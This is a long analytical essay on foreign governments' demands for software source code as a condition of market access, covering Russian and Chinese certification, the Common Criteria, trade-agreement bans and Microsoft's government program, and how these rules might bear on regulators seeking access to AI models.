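# Source-code disclosure to foreign governments as a condition of market access, and what it shows about demands for AI model access

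## What governments ask to see, and why

Some governments require foreign technology companies to disclose their software's source code before selling it in the country. Microsoft began showing Windows code to governments in 2003. By 2017 Russian agencies were reviewing the code of Western security products before approving them for sale. By January 2026 India had proposed a similar rule for phones, according to *India proposes requiring smartphone makers to share source code with govt* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. Governments usually cite security. Companies object that the reviews expose trade secrets and may help hackers, and some have given up sales rather than agree. In 2026 a similar dispute arose over AI models, which foreign states wanted to test.

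### Source code and binaries

Source code is the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do. Dorobantu, Ostmann and Hitrova give a short example in the programming language Python in their chapter for trade negotiators in *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade*, published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR). The program reads the user's age, checks whether it is 18 or more, and prints a message about whether that person can vote in UK elections. Anyone who reads English can more or less follow the code.

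Customers of closed software receive a binary rather than the source code. The binary is the machine-readable program that runs on their equipment, and a tool called a compiler builds it from the source code. *REFORGE* (2026), a paper on reading binaries, explains that a C program is compiled in stages, each of which discards things that a human needs and a processor does not: names, comments and types. An optimizing compiler also merges identical pieces of code, moves calculations around and deletes code that never runs. Vendors typically strip out any remaining labels before shipping.

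Nobody can recover the original source code from a binary with certainty, because many different source texts can compile to the same binary. The practical aim, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of recovery methods, is readable code that does the same thing. A decompiler, which attempts to produce such code, might give back the voting program with a variable named "local_48" where the programmer wrote "age". *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) criticizes names like this and examines AI language models as a remedy. The models can improve the output, but without a numerical measure of improvement they stray from the goal over long tasks and introduce subtle errors.

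A buyer can run the program and watch it, but this shows only what the program did during the test. Volkswagen engineers wrote software that made cars run cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. In *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, the security technologist Schneier (2019) concluded that buyers must trust their suppliers completely and cannot verify that the suppliers deserve it. That goes a little far, since analysts do find flaws and backdoors in binaries, though ruling them out is hard. Source code makes it easier to rule them out, but not with certainty. According to the CEPR paper, access gives a much clearer picture of any software, but a complete understanding of some very complex systems is impossible.

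A reviewer also needs proof that the binary in use was built from the source code under review, which is known as build equivalence. Fortune (2019) reported that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, could not prove this for the code it had submitted to a review centre in Britain. Equivalence has to be proved again after each update, which is presumably why the Indian proposal would also make phone makers notify a government centre of major updates and security patches before releasing them.

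### A firewall for a foreign ministry

Suppose a company is selling a firewall, a device that filters traffic between an office network and the internet, to another country's foreign ministry. The ministry asks to see the source code first, and the company agrees. After two weeks, an engineer working for the ministry finds a few lines that let in anyone who types a certain fixed password that isn't in the manual. This is a backdoor, a hidden way into the product that someone put there on purpose. The ministry cancels the order. Defenders of source-code review promise that it will catch problems like this.

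Now suppose there is no such password, but the engineer notices that one routine copies incoming data into memory without checking its length, because a programmer forgot to include the check. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make the program do what its owner does not allow. An outsider could take over the firewall by sending an overlong message. The engineer can tell the company, which then repairs the flaw for all its customers, or tell only the local intelligence service. If only the service is told, it has a way into every other office that runs the same firewall, quite possibly including ministries in the company's home state, without the company knowing.

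Keeping quiet has a downside for the ministry, because its own firewall has the same flaw. But the ministry knows where the flaw is and can put a second filter in front of it, which the other customers can't do.

It can be hard to tell a deliberate backdoor from an accidental flaw, because someone who wants a deniable backdoor will write it to look as if a programmer forgot a security check.

### Forms of disclosure, from least to most

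What a vendor gives up depends mostly on who controls the room, the tools and the notes.

The mildest form of disclosure is written documentation. Under Microsoft's *Technical Data* offering, for instance, agencies receive internal white papers and architecture documents and can question engineers, but they see no source code. They need no special room or tools to read the documents, and can keep notes subject to the agreed confidentiality terms. The vendor keeps control by choosing which documents to provide.

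The next form of access is read-only viewing online. Microsoft lets approved officials browse and search the code of products such as Windows and Exchange through its own web portal, so it supplies the tools and decides which code appears. The officials can work from their own offices, so Microsoft has little control over what they write down. Microsoft suggests looking for vulnerabilities as one use of this access.

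A clean room is a secured room or laboratory where reviewers cannot copy or alter the code they read. A vendor that keeps a permanent one for approved visitors usually calls it a transparency center. The vendor owns the room and writes the rules. Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, let visitors bring their own analysis software but no electronic devices, and they could not take away software, printouts "or other artifacts", which seems to cover notes (Cisco 2015). Its later terms still required visitors to leave their tools behind (Cisco 2020). At Huawei's center in Brussels, the company also provides the testing tools, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei's EU Cyber Security Hub Aims to Assure on No Product Backdoors*. *The Cyber Security Transparency Centre in Brussels* (Hugenschmidt 2023), a friendly account of a visit, describes cramped, windowless rooms with a desk and a screen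 or two, where customers view code that stays in Shenzhen. Some vendors let visitors do more than read the code. Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, allows them to rebuild it and compare the result with the released product, to check that the product was built from the code they reviewed (build equivalence).

Vendors cannot check what a reviewer remembers from an inspection. Cisco's contract requires visitors to report any vulnerability they find, but Cisco has no obvious way of knowing when one of them fails to do so.

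Some governments approve testing companies, called accredited laboratories, to review products on their behalf. A vendor whose code goes to one loses much of its say over who reads it, but may still control where the review happens. Fortune's *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017), a Reuters investigation, reports that the head of the Russian laboratory Echelon said its engineers worked in special facilities under the vendors' control, and that the antivirus company McAfee said its reviews took place on company premises in the United States. The laboratory's engineers do the testing, with whatever tools the facility's owner permits, and the regulator uses their findings to make its decision, so the laboratory's independence matters a great deal. Symantec, another American security company, stopped cooperating because Echelon did not meet its standard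 for independence. The Indian proposal would also take the choice of location away from the vendor, by requiring reviews to happen at designated laboratories in India.

Escrow means depositing a copy of the source code with a third party, who releases it only on agreed terms, for example if the vendor goes out of business. Until then the third party controls access and ordinarily nobody reads the code, so there are no disputes over reviewers' tools or notes. This can make escrow less intrusive day to day than a laboratory review. But the vendor gives up more in one respect, because a complete copy leaves its premises and the vendor must rely on the third party to keep it secure. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025), a policy brief on a planned digital agreement in Southeast Asia, cites a 2019 Indonesian regulation that requires suppliers of customised software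 for public bodies to either hand over the source code or place it in escrow.

The last form of disclosure is giving a full copy of the code to the government, which then controls where it is examined, which tools are used and what notes are kept. Its engineers can study the code for years, run any analysis they like and compare it with every later release. A contract may forbid them to pass it on, but the vendor has little means of checking, and asking for the copy back achieves nothing if there are others. Some procurement contracts even transfer the intellectual property rights to the buyer.

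### Three motives behind one request

Governments say they want grounds for believing that a product has no backdoors and few serious flaws. At the launch of Russia's participation in Microsoft's program, Microsoft (2003) reported that the head of Atlas, the body that signed for Russia, said the unavailability of source code had limited the authorities' desire to use Microsoft products. There is no need to assume bad faith, since American officials had the same worry about Huawei, whose home state could order it to put backdoors in the equipment it sells abroad.

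A second possible motive is intelligence gathering. Current and former US officials told Reuters in 2017 that Russian reviews were an opportunity to find exploitable flaws. The FSB, which was behind many of the requests, was both a product regulator and a security service that Washington accused of hacking. The blogger Jones raised a similar suspicion about Britain, asking whether its review centre for Huawei code also existed to find flaws for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Jones was speculating, on the grounds that the centre's staff needed the most thorough level of security clearance to read code that Jones thought was not very secret.

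A state may also seek industrial advantage, hoping that its own companies will learn how a foreign rival's product works. Rob Joyce, then the White House cyber security coordinator, called code inspection as a condition of market entry protectionist (Fortune, 2017). The CEPR analysis is more favorable to this aim. It lists innovation and economic development among the reasons for disclosure rules, and mentions technology transfer to developing economies as a case where the argument may carry particular weight.

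All three motives produce the same request because they call for much the same work. An engineer looking for backdoors and one looking for a way to break in both want the complete code, plenty of time and good tools, and both will probably start with the parts that handle passwords, encryption and incoming data. An engineer studying the design for a domestic competitor wants the same access, though perhaps to different files. The motives diverge afterwards, when someone decides, without the vendor present, whether to report a finding, keep it or pass it to a company. A state can also have more than one motive. A regulator may sincerely want assurance but be unable to promise anything on behalf of the intelligence service.

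The terms a state insists on give some hint of why it wants access. A ban on copying barely hinders a state that only wants assurance, provided its reviewers can use proper tools. It seriously hinders industrial copying, since a competitor would want large amounts of code. It does much less to prevent intelligence gathering, because a reviewer can remember a single vulnerability. The usual clean-room rules therefore protect the vendor's trade secrets better than they protect its other customers.

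### Offered, required for contracts, required for any sale

How much pressure a request puts on a vendor depends on what the vendor loses by refusing.

Some disclosure is voluntary in that no law requires it. Microsoft's *Government Security Program* has participants from over 40 countries and international organizations, and Cisco opened its service to any customer willing to travel, pay and follow the rules. Both companies still face commercial pressure, however, because a wary buyer can choose another supplier. Cisco said it set up its service in response to customer requests.

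In other cases, disclosure is a condition of government contracts, as with the Indonesian regulation and the limited source-code audits that the US government carries out for defense contracts and other sensitive work. A vendor that refuses can still sell to everyone except the government. This kind of disclosure requirement is the easiest to defend. Ron Culler, the chief technology officer of a security provider, said in Channel Futures' *Why Partners Should Care About Russian Mandatory Source Code Reviews* that wanting to inspect foreign software with access to a government's inner workings was "basic operational security".

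The strictest rules require disclosure before a product can be sold to anyone. Russia did this for products such as firewalls, antivirus software and programs containing encryption. Symantec refused to comply and said afterward that it did minimal business there. India's proposal would cover a market of nearly 750 million phones. Harris, a second commentator in the same trade-press article, argued that a government's only rational motive for a general-market rule is to learn about vulnerabilities, since it will not necessarily use the software itself.

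This seems too quick. Governments already require approval before anyone may sell a car or a medical device, and they have reason to care about the code inside. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients doses hundreds of times too high, largely because of errors in its source code. But Harris has a point that the demand is unusual. When Dorobantu, Ostmann and Hitrova wrote their chapter, such approvals rarely involved reading source code; authorities far more often obtained it afterwards, in an investigation or a lawsuit. MAIT, the industry group for phone makers in India, made a similar objection to the Indian plan, saying that major countries elsewhere had no such requirement.

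### The evidence and its main gap

Evidence about these demands comes from laws and trade agreements, vendors' terms, investigative reporting, official decisions, records of bargaining, leaks of code, and experiments on how well people find flaws by reading code. The main gap is in what the reviews found, because they are confidential. Cisco typically does not publish results, and Microsoft in 2003 let each government decide whether to reveal even that it was taking part. States do not publish what they learned either, except for Britain in its yearly reports on Huawei. None of the officials who spoke to Reuters in 2017 could name a hack that a Russian review had made possible, but this could mean either that the reviews were harmless or that any hacks were kept secret. A proposed Pentagon rule, which the law firm Steptoe has described, would make vendors report whether they had let foreign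 governments or persons review certain code at any time since August 2013. These reports would give a partial record of who reviewed code, but not of what they found.

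## What laws require and what trade agreements forbid

Legal texts are the most publicly accessible part of the evidence. They show what a government may demand and what a vendor loses by refusing, but not how often officials make these demands or what reviewers find in the code.

### Russian certification

Two Russian agencies certify security products. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which belongs to the Defense Ministry, covers firewalls, antivirus programs and similar tools. The FSB mainly covers encryption. A product needs a certificate if it will protect state secrets or government information systems, and in some cases if it will protect personal data or critical infrastructure.

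On paper, the certification requirement did not cover every sale, and a private retailer in Moscow could ordinarily buy an uncertified firewall. Anyone importing encryption products into Russia, however, needs either a notification registered with the FSB or a licence. In practice, the state and the companies it owned or supervised made up so much of the Russian market for security products that a vendor without a certificate had few customers left.

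The vendor or its Russian distributor applies to the agency, and an accredited laboratory tests the product at the applicant's expense. A separate certification body checks the laboratory's report before the agency decides. The material the laboratory receives depends on how sensitive the intended use is. For two decades the main text was a 1999 guidance document on "undeclared capabilities", meaning functions that the documentation omits or misdescribes and that someone could use to breach security. It set four levels of control. Even at the lowest level, for confidential information that is not a state secret, the vendor had to supply source code. The laboratory then checked that the code was complete, contained nothing superfluous, and matched the binary. At higher levels it also traced how the parts of the program call one another.

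Russia was asking for build equivalence long before Huawei's failure to prove it in Britain made news. The 1999 document is quite a sensible specification for finding backdoors, but it covers only whether a product deserves a certificate and leaves out whom the laboratory should tell about a flaw. The reviews of Western products that Reuters uncovered in 2017 took place under these rules.

FSTEC has since moved to a scale of six "trust levels", which it introduced in 2018 and reissued in 2020. More sensitive uses require deeper analysis.

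A vendor that refuses gets no certificate, and customers who need a certified product have to buy a different one. Until 2022, vendors could choose between showing their code and losing the state as a customer. Two presidential decrees have since removed much of that choice. The first, in March 2022, barred state customers from buying foreign software for important critical infrastructure without special approval, and barred state bodies from using it there at all from January 2025. The second, in May 2022, required government bodies, state companies and other important organizations to stop using security products from "unfriendly" countries by the same date. As a result, disclosure no longer gives a Western firewall maker access to the customers for whom certification mattered most.

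### Chinese certification and security reviews

In 2008, China announced that it would require certificates for the sale of 13 types of security product, including firewalls, secure routers and smart-card operating systems. Chinese laboratories would do the testing, and foreign vendors feared having to give them the source code of their encryption. Protests from the United States, the European Union and Japan led China to postpone the rule by a year and limit it to government purchases. The narrower rule took effect in May 2010. This was a considerable concession, but the testing itself did not change.

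A separate scheme from 2007 grades Chinese computer systems by how much damage their failure would do. For the upper grades, it called for security products from Chinese-controlled companies that own the core technology. Foreign vendors could not qualify by disclosing their source code.

The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 brought back the general-market rule by requiring critical network equipment and specialized security products to pass certification or testing by a qualified Chinese body before sale. In 2023 the government merged the older certification scheme and a police sales licence into this system. The law does not mention source code. The technical standards and the laboratories determine what a vendor must submit, so a foreign company can't tell from the law how much it will have to disclose.

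China also reviews individual purchases. An operator of critical infrastructure must apply for a cybersecurity review before buying a product that might affect national security. Under the rules, last revised in 2022, reviewers must consider whether the product could let someone control or disrupt the infrastructure and whether its supply could be cut off for political reasons. The operator must make its supplier cooperate, but the rules again don't specify whether cooperation includes disclosing source code. In May 2023 the regulator announced that the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed a review, and told infrastructure operators to stop buying its products. The regulator published no technical findings.

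American officials saw all this as partly industrial policy. In a submission to the US International Trade Commission, Brookings noted that the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade agreements, had treated source-code demands as part of forced technology transfer in China. China's 2014 draft bank rules, which included an explicit demand for source code, gave American officials a good example.

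China's Cryptography Law, however, in force since January 2020, forbids government departments to require makers of commercial encryption, or the bodies that test it, to disclose source code to them. This goes further than most Western law. But the ban covers only disclosure to officials, so a testing laboratory may still read the code, and vendors have to trust the laboratory to keep it from the state. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have also had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The state therefore learns of new vulnerabilities, many of them presumably still unrepaired, without anyone having to read source code.

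### The Common Criteria

Western governments also have laboratories read source code. Their main framework is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. A vendor pays a laboratory licensed by a national authority, and the authority issues a certificate if the product passes.

The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Up to EAL3, the laboratory works from design documents, manuals and its own tests. From EAL4, the vendor must also make the source code available. The vendor has to show how the design corresponds to a sample of the code at EAL4 and EAL5, and to all of it at EAL6 and EAL7. Few commercial products go above EAL4, apart from smart cards and similar devices.

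About 30 countries have agreed to recognize one another's certificates. Suppose the firewall maker in the earlier example wants to sell to ministries in Canada, Germany and Japan. Instead of three laboratories that might each want to test the product, one laboratory tests it, perhaps in the vendor's home state, and the other two governments see the certificate and a public description of what the laboratory tested. Fewer people learn about any flaws, and the vendor can usually choose a laboratory in a country it trusts.

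Recognition mostly stops below the level at which evaluators review source code. Members used to have to accept each other's certificates up to EAL4. Since 2014 the limit has been EAL2, unless the evaluation follows requirements that members wrote jointly for that type of product, in which case it is still EAL4. A ministry that wants the assurance of a source-code review can therefore insist on its own, even if a laboratory in another member country has already reviewed the same code. European countries recognize each other's certificates at higher levels. An older arrangement covered EAL4, and higher levels for smart cards and a few other devices, until a common EU scheme took over in 2025.

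Russia and China have adopted versions of the standard but do not belong to the worldwide arrangement. Their laboratories can use much the same method, but their governments need not accept a certificate from Canada, so a vendor has to disclose again. India belongs to the arrangement and has issued certificates since 2013, but it still proposed its own reviews of phone software. The arrangement makes it easier for governments to trust another country's laboratory, but it does not help when a government prefers to use its own.

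### Clauses that ban the demand

Since the mid-2010s, trade negotiators have tried to forbid governments from demanding source code. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States negotiated with eleven other countries and then abandoned, contained an early and influential clause of this kind. The remaining eleven kept it in their successor agreement, the CPTPP. Under the clause, a government may not require access to source code as a condition for importing, selling or using software from another member country. DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry, explained that the clause covers "mass-market software". It excludes software used for critical infrastructure, so a member could still demand the source code of a program that runs a power grid.

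The United States, Mexico and Canada went further in the USMCA, which took effect in 2020. Article 19.16, in the *Digital Trade* chapter, has no mass-market limit. It bars the three governments from requiring access to a program's source code, "or to an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for its import, distribution, sale or use. The chapter defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", but does not define source code. Without the algorithm wording, a regulator might ask a company to explain in plain language how its program ranks search results, and truthfully say that it had not asked for code.

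The two European agreements are worded differently. The EU–Japan agreement bars a government from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, source code" owned by someone from the other side, and the *Digital Trade* title of the EU–UK agreement contains almost the same ban. Neither text limits the ban to demands made "as a condition for" something, so on its face it also covers demands unrelated to market entry, such as an order to a company that has been selling for years, which makes the exceptions more important. Neither text mentions algorithms, though Britain added them in its own later agreement with Japan, according to a UK government explainer.

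| Agreement | What the ban covers | Exceptions for regulators and courts | Government procurement | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Source code of mass-market software | None for investigations in general; governments may require changes to code so that it complies with the law | Outside the chapter | Outside the ban |
| USMCA | Source code of any software, and algorithms expressed in it | A specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case | Outside the chapter | No separate exception |
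| EU–Japan | Source code of any software | Courts, tribunals and authorities in competition and intellectual-property cases; certification if a general or security exception applies | Voluntary access allowed | No separate exception |
| EU–UK | Source code of any software | Courts, competition authorities and regulators of online public safety; certification if a general or security exception applies | Voluntary access allowed | No separate exception |

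All four texts allow a government to request source code as a customer. The European texts do this by treating access under a procurement contract as voluntary. That is legally correct, since no vendor has to bid, but a vendor that depends on state contracts may feel no freer to refuse than one facing a statute that requires disclosure.

The agreements differ most over whether a regulator can inspect code before anything has gone wrong. The USMCA lets a regulator obtain code for a "specific" inspection or examination. An agency that suspects a particular car of cheating on emissions tests could clearly use this. An agency that wants to read the code of every new car before approving it probably could not, because access would then be a condition of sale and the exception would undo the rule. The European texts address certification directly, but only by referring to other provisions in the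 same treaty. The EU–Japan clause refers to several, including Article 1.5 of the *Agreement Between the European Union and Japan for an Economic Partnership* (2018). That article allows a government any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in connection with nuclear materials, military supplies, or war and other international emergencies. A peacetime review of consumer phones would hardly fit. The government would have to rely on the general exceptions instead, which usually means showing that the review was necessary for a purpose such as public safety.

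The USMCA's security exception has no such list and lets each country judge for itself what its essential security requires. If a government called a review a matter of national security, it would be hard to challenge under that agreement.

Critics think the clauses protect too much. *EU-Japan trade agreement enables Internet of Cheating Things*, by the European digital-rights group FFII, argued that the exceptions were too limited to allow proper audits. It quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who complained that casino software gets better scrutiny than the software in voting machines and cars. The objection has some force for routine inspections, which regulators use to check slot machines. It has less force for investigations, at least under the USMCA, whose exception covers cheating like Volkswagen's.

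A simpler problem is that the clauses don't bind the countries whose reviews most worried American officials. Russia and China have never been part of the TPP framework, as *Cybersecurity Provisions in Trade Agreements* (2019) observed, and neither country is party to the other three agreements. The governments that did sign had seldom demanded source code as a condition of sale.

### The American reversal of 2023

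The one negotiation that might have changed this took place at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where about 90 members, including Russia and China, were discussing rules for electronic commerce. The United States had proposed a ban on requiring companies to disclose source code. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for the ban, along with its proposals on cross-border data flows and on rules that force companies to store data locally. The law firm Wiley's *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023) described the proposals as widely supported.

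USTR (2023) explained that many countries, including the United States, were re-examining their approach to data and source code, and that it wanted to leave "enough policy space for those debates to unfold". In other words, the United States did not want to promise other countries that it would never require something Congress might soon want to require. Reuters reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wanted tighter rules for large technology companies, praised the decision. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, also welcomed it. Its *SC Statement on USTR JSI E-Commerce Decision* (2023) said the decision validated what governments in the Global South had been arguing for seven years.

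Opponents said that USTR had no right to change the policy by itself. Senator Ron Wyden said the move contradicted the mission that Congress had given the agency. *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*, from the think tank CSIS, made the same point, noting that Congress had approved these negotiating objectives by 385 to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. CCIA (2023), a trade association for technology companies, called the decision a retreat from American leadership.

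How much policy space was at stake depends on the kind of regulation. A US regulator investigating a particular company would have lost little, assuming the WTO rule copied the USMCA's exception. A regulator that wanted to examine every product of some type before release would have lost a good deal, and by late 2023 such reviews were a real possibility for AI. American vendors probably gave up less than they said, because China had shown little interest in a source-code ban and a WTO text would very likely have had a broad security exception. The draft that most participants settled on in July 2024 contained no source-code rule.

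### A return through bilateral deals

Two years later the United States was again seeking bans on forced source-code disclosure, this time from one country at a time and under threat of tariffs. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), signed on October 26, forbids Malaysia from requiring American companies to transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. The United States makes no matching promise about Malaysian companies, so it keeps the policy space it wanted in 2023 while limiting Malaysia's.

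The exceptions combine those in the earlier agreements, covering procurement, commercial contracts, financial regulation and, as in the USMCA, specific investigations. Malaysia may also require access to software for critical infrastructure, but only as far as necessary to keep the infrastructure working.

Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) read the agreement more generously in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), which says the country can still obtain technology or information for law enforcement, national security, financial audits and official investigations. Most of this follows from the agreement's text, but the article on source code has no exception for national security. For that, the ministry would have to rely on a later article that recognizes each country's existing WTO rights to protect its essential security. That article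 may well be enough, but it is a weaker basis than the ministry's answer suggests.

Giving up the right to demand source code from American companies was a small concession for Malaysia compared with the trade at stake. In the same document, the ministry openly explained why Malaysia signed. The United States was the country's largest export market, buying goods worth 198.65 billion ringgit in 2024. Without the agreement, the ministry said, those goods would face tariffs of 24% or more instead of 19%, and none would be exempt.

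Enforcement also favors the stronger party. The agreement provides for no tribunal, so a government that thinks the other has broken a promise may act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". For the United States, this could mean raising tariffs. But the agreement doesn't bind either government until 60 days after both certify that they have completed their legal procedures, and either can leave on 180 days' notice.

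The older North American clause remains in place so far. In 2026 the three USMCA governments began a joint review of the agreement, and digital trade is among the subjects under negotiation. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) reports that, as of October 18, the rules on source code had not changed and the next round of US-Mexico talks had no date.

### Would the clauses stop a regulator from asking for an AI model?

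Often no clause applies, because each protects only software owned by someone from another member country, and the United States is not a party to the CPTPP or the two European agreements. A British regulator could ask an American developer for its model without breaching any of the three. The European Commission could likewise seek access to an American general-purpose model under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. American developers can invoke a source-code ban against Canada and Mexico, against Japan under a 2019 digital trade agreement, and against Malaysia if the new agreement is in force.

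Suppose Canada refuses to let an American company release a model until a Canadian agency has tested it. If the agency wants only query access, meaning it sends the model questions and studies the answers, the source-code article doesn't prevent this, because the agency receives no code or description of an algorithm. Other parts of the chapter might still apply. Canada cannot treat American digital products worse than similar ones from elsewhere, so it would be wise to test Canadian models too. It also cannot require a company to use computers in Canada as a condition of doing business there, which could rule out making the company install the model on a local server for the tests.

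The article clearly applies if the agency asks for the program that trained the model, because training programs are source code. Canada could not make access to that program a condition of release, but it could demand the program later, with safeguards against leaks, to investigate a particular incident. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research institute critical of the agreement, warns that the article could impede AI regulation. This seems right for rules that require disclosure before release.

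Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are hard to classify. They are not source code in the ordinary sense, because no programmer wrote them and nobody can read them as instructions. They might count as an algorithm, since running them through the model's code produces a result by a sequence of steps. But the USMCA protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and what the model has learned is stored in the weights, in a separate file. Read literally, the ban does not cover a demand for weights alone.

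A developer could reply that weights are useless without the code that runs them, so a demand for a working copy of the model is partly a demand for code, unless the developer supplies that code as a binary. Companies may also read the clauses broadly. In a report on right-to-repair laws, the consumer coalition TACD warned that manufacturers might invoke source-code clauses even against duties that mainly concern binaries. If a tribunal accepted that these clauses protect binaries, it could more easily extend them to weights, since people can't readily read either. No trade tribunal appears to have ruled on this. The narrow reading, which excludes weights, is still better because the negotiators chose "source code" when they could have written "software".

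The Malaysian agreement leaves much less doubt about weights, which are surely a "particular technology" or "other proprietary knowledge". Even query access might count as access to a technology if Malaysia made it a condition of doing business. But the exception for investigations still mentions only source code and algorithms. Read literally, the agreement would let Malaysia obtain a developer's source code to investigate an accident but not make the developer hand over the weights, although the weights would be more useful for most questions about why a model behaved as it did. This omission is probably an oversight, but a developer's lawyers would be likely to notice it.

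Under the agreement between Britain and the EU, the regulator has the stronger position. If a British agency asked a French developer for its code, the developer could cite the general ban, but the agency could cite the exception for the safety of users online, which seems to fit a public chatbot well. The agreement also forbids either side from requiring prior authorization for a service "solely on the ground that the service is provided online". This rule would probably not prevent a licensing requirement for powerful models, because the requirement would be based on what the models can do.

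## What vendors' transparency programs allow

The terms that vendors publish for their voluntary disclosure programs show what they were willing to give and what they held back.

### Microsoft's offer to governments

Microsoft launched its Government Security Program in January 2003, with NATO and the Russian state enterprise Atlas as the first signatories, and charged them nothing. The press attributed the program to competition from Linux, a free operating system whose source code anyone may read, change and build. The German government had said in June 2002 that it would standardize on Linux, and Galli (2003), in *Microsoft Launches Government Security Program*, described Microsoft as trying to stem the move to it. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (2003) reported that this was a common view. Microsoft's executives didn't mention Linux at the launch,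 but the explanation is plausible, because the program offered governments access to source code, which was one of the things they liked about Linux.

Microsoft offered governments only part of what Linux did. Officials could read the code of Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003 through a review tool that Microsoft licensed to them, but they could not alter, recompile or disclose it, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code*. They could also spend a week or two at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond to see how the company developed and tested its software. The ban on recompiling was a serious limit, because officials who could not build Windows from the code could not check whether the copies they ran had been built from the code they had read.

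About 60 countries were eligible for Microsoft's program. Microsoft excluded states under American trade embargoes, which then included Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and it considered each country's laws and record on intellectual property. These criteria addressed sanctions and copying but did little about espionage, and Russia and China both qualified. Craig Mundie, Microsoft's chief technical officer, also expected to work with agencies responsible mainly for security, so intelligence services were always likely to be among the code's readers.

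In 2015, when Microsoft opened a transparency center in Brussels, the program had 42 member agencies from 23 governments, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Opens Transparency Center in Europe*. Microsoft now counts more than 100 agencies and has four centers. Besides Windows, the online portal shows selected code from products such as Office and SQL Server, and Microsoft typically requires agencies to study the code there before they visit a center. Visitors to the centers can also run analysis tools. Siew (2016), in *Microsoft opens up source code, offers cyber security expertise to governments*, reported that governments could use their own tools at the Singapore center.

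Microsoft has also announced plans to extend the program to its cloud services (*Expand Government Security Program for Azure services*). Build equivalence is even harder to check there, because cloud software runs on the vendor's machines and the customer never has a binary to compare with the code.

### The Russian agreement

*Microsoft Giving Russia Access to Code* noted that Atlas signed with the authorization of FAPSI, an intelligence and surveillance agency that was formerly part of the KGB. Two months after the launch, President Putin abolished FAPSI and moved much of it into the FSB.

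In 2010 Microsoft and Atlas extended the agreement to Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 R2, Office 2010 and SQL Server. *Microsoft Opens Windows for FSB*, in The Moscow Times, reports that the new terms also let Atlas and the FSB share their conclusions about the code with other state bodies. This concession mattered even though Microsoft still controlled the code, because a description of a flaw is more useful to a spy agency trying to break into Windows than the source code alone.

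Microsoft wanted to sell more to the Russian state. Nikolai Pryanishnikov, its president for Russia, said state contracts brought in about 10% of its Russian revenue, or roughly $100 million a year if an outside analyst's estimate of $1 billion for that revenue was right. Microsoft also hoped to compete for contracts in schools, where the education ministry was introducing Linux. In 2011 Pryanishnikov said that, after further integration work, he would like to give the FSB the source code of Skype, the internet telephone service Microsoft was buying (The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Mulls Code to FSB* (2011)).

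Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022 but does not appear to have announced an end to the Russian agreement. Its current description of the program doesn't name the participating countries, so it is unclear whether Russian agencies still have access.

### The Chinese agreement

The China Information Technology Security Certification Center (CNITSEC), which tests and certifies security products, signed Microsoft's source-code agreement for China in February 2003. Officials would log in with a smart card to read the code online. According to Microsoft (2003), the agreement also let the Chinese side authorize other agencies to do information security research. The signing fulfilled part of a 2002 memorandum on cooperation in the software industry, so the deal served an industrial purpose as well as a security one.

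That September CNITSEC opened its own source-code review laboratory in Beijing. Seven partners received access through it, including Topsec and Venus, two Chinese makers of security products, and an institute of what Microsoft's announcement, *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003), called the "Ministry of Security". According to the announcement, CNITSEC had written the laboratory's regulations. China, rather than Microsoft, therefore controlled the laboratory and its rules, and Microsoft did not explain whether or how it would supervise the people reading the code.

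There is good evidence that CNITSEC belongs to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, although CNITSEC has never acknowledged it. Recorded Future's *China’s Cybersecurity Law Gives the Ministry of State Security Unprecedented New Powers* (2017) drew on academic research and pointed out that Wu Shizhong, the director who welcomed Microsoft's code in 2003, identified himself as an MSS official. Kozy (2022), in *Adam Kozy Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that CNITSEC was the ministry's 13th Bureau and helped supply it with hacking tools. Recorded Future (2025) also linked CNITSEC to the former 13th Bureau, but thought the bureau's work went well beyond CNITSEC. These accounts are all American and partly rely on one another, but Wu's description of himself is harder to dismiss. It is not clear how much Microsoft knew about this in 2003.

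The evidence that anyone used the access for hacking is much weaker. In a 2009 State Department cable, which WikiLeaks later obtained, security analysts noted that Topsec had employed a well-known hacker, Lin Yong, and had trained an army officer. They saw a "strong possibility" that China was using private companies' talent for offensive and defensive cyber operations. They did not claim that the Windows code had played a part in any attack, although the headline above the published text in *US embassy cables* mentions fears that China used Microsoft's code to plot cyber warfare. By the analysts' dates, Lin left Topsec in March 2003, six months before the company gained access to the code.

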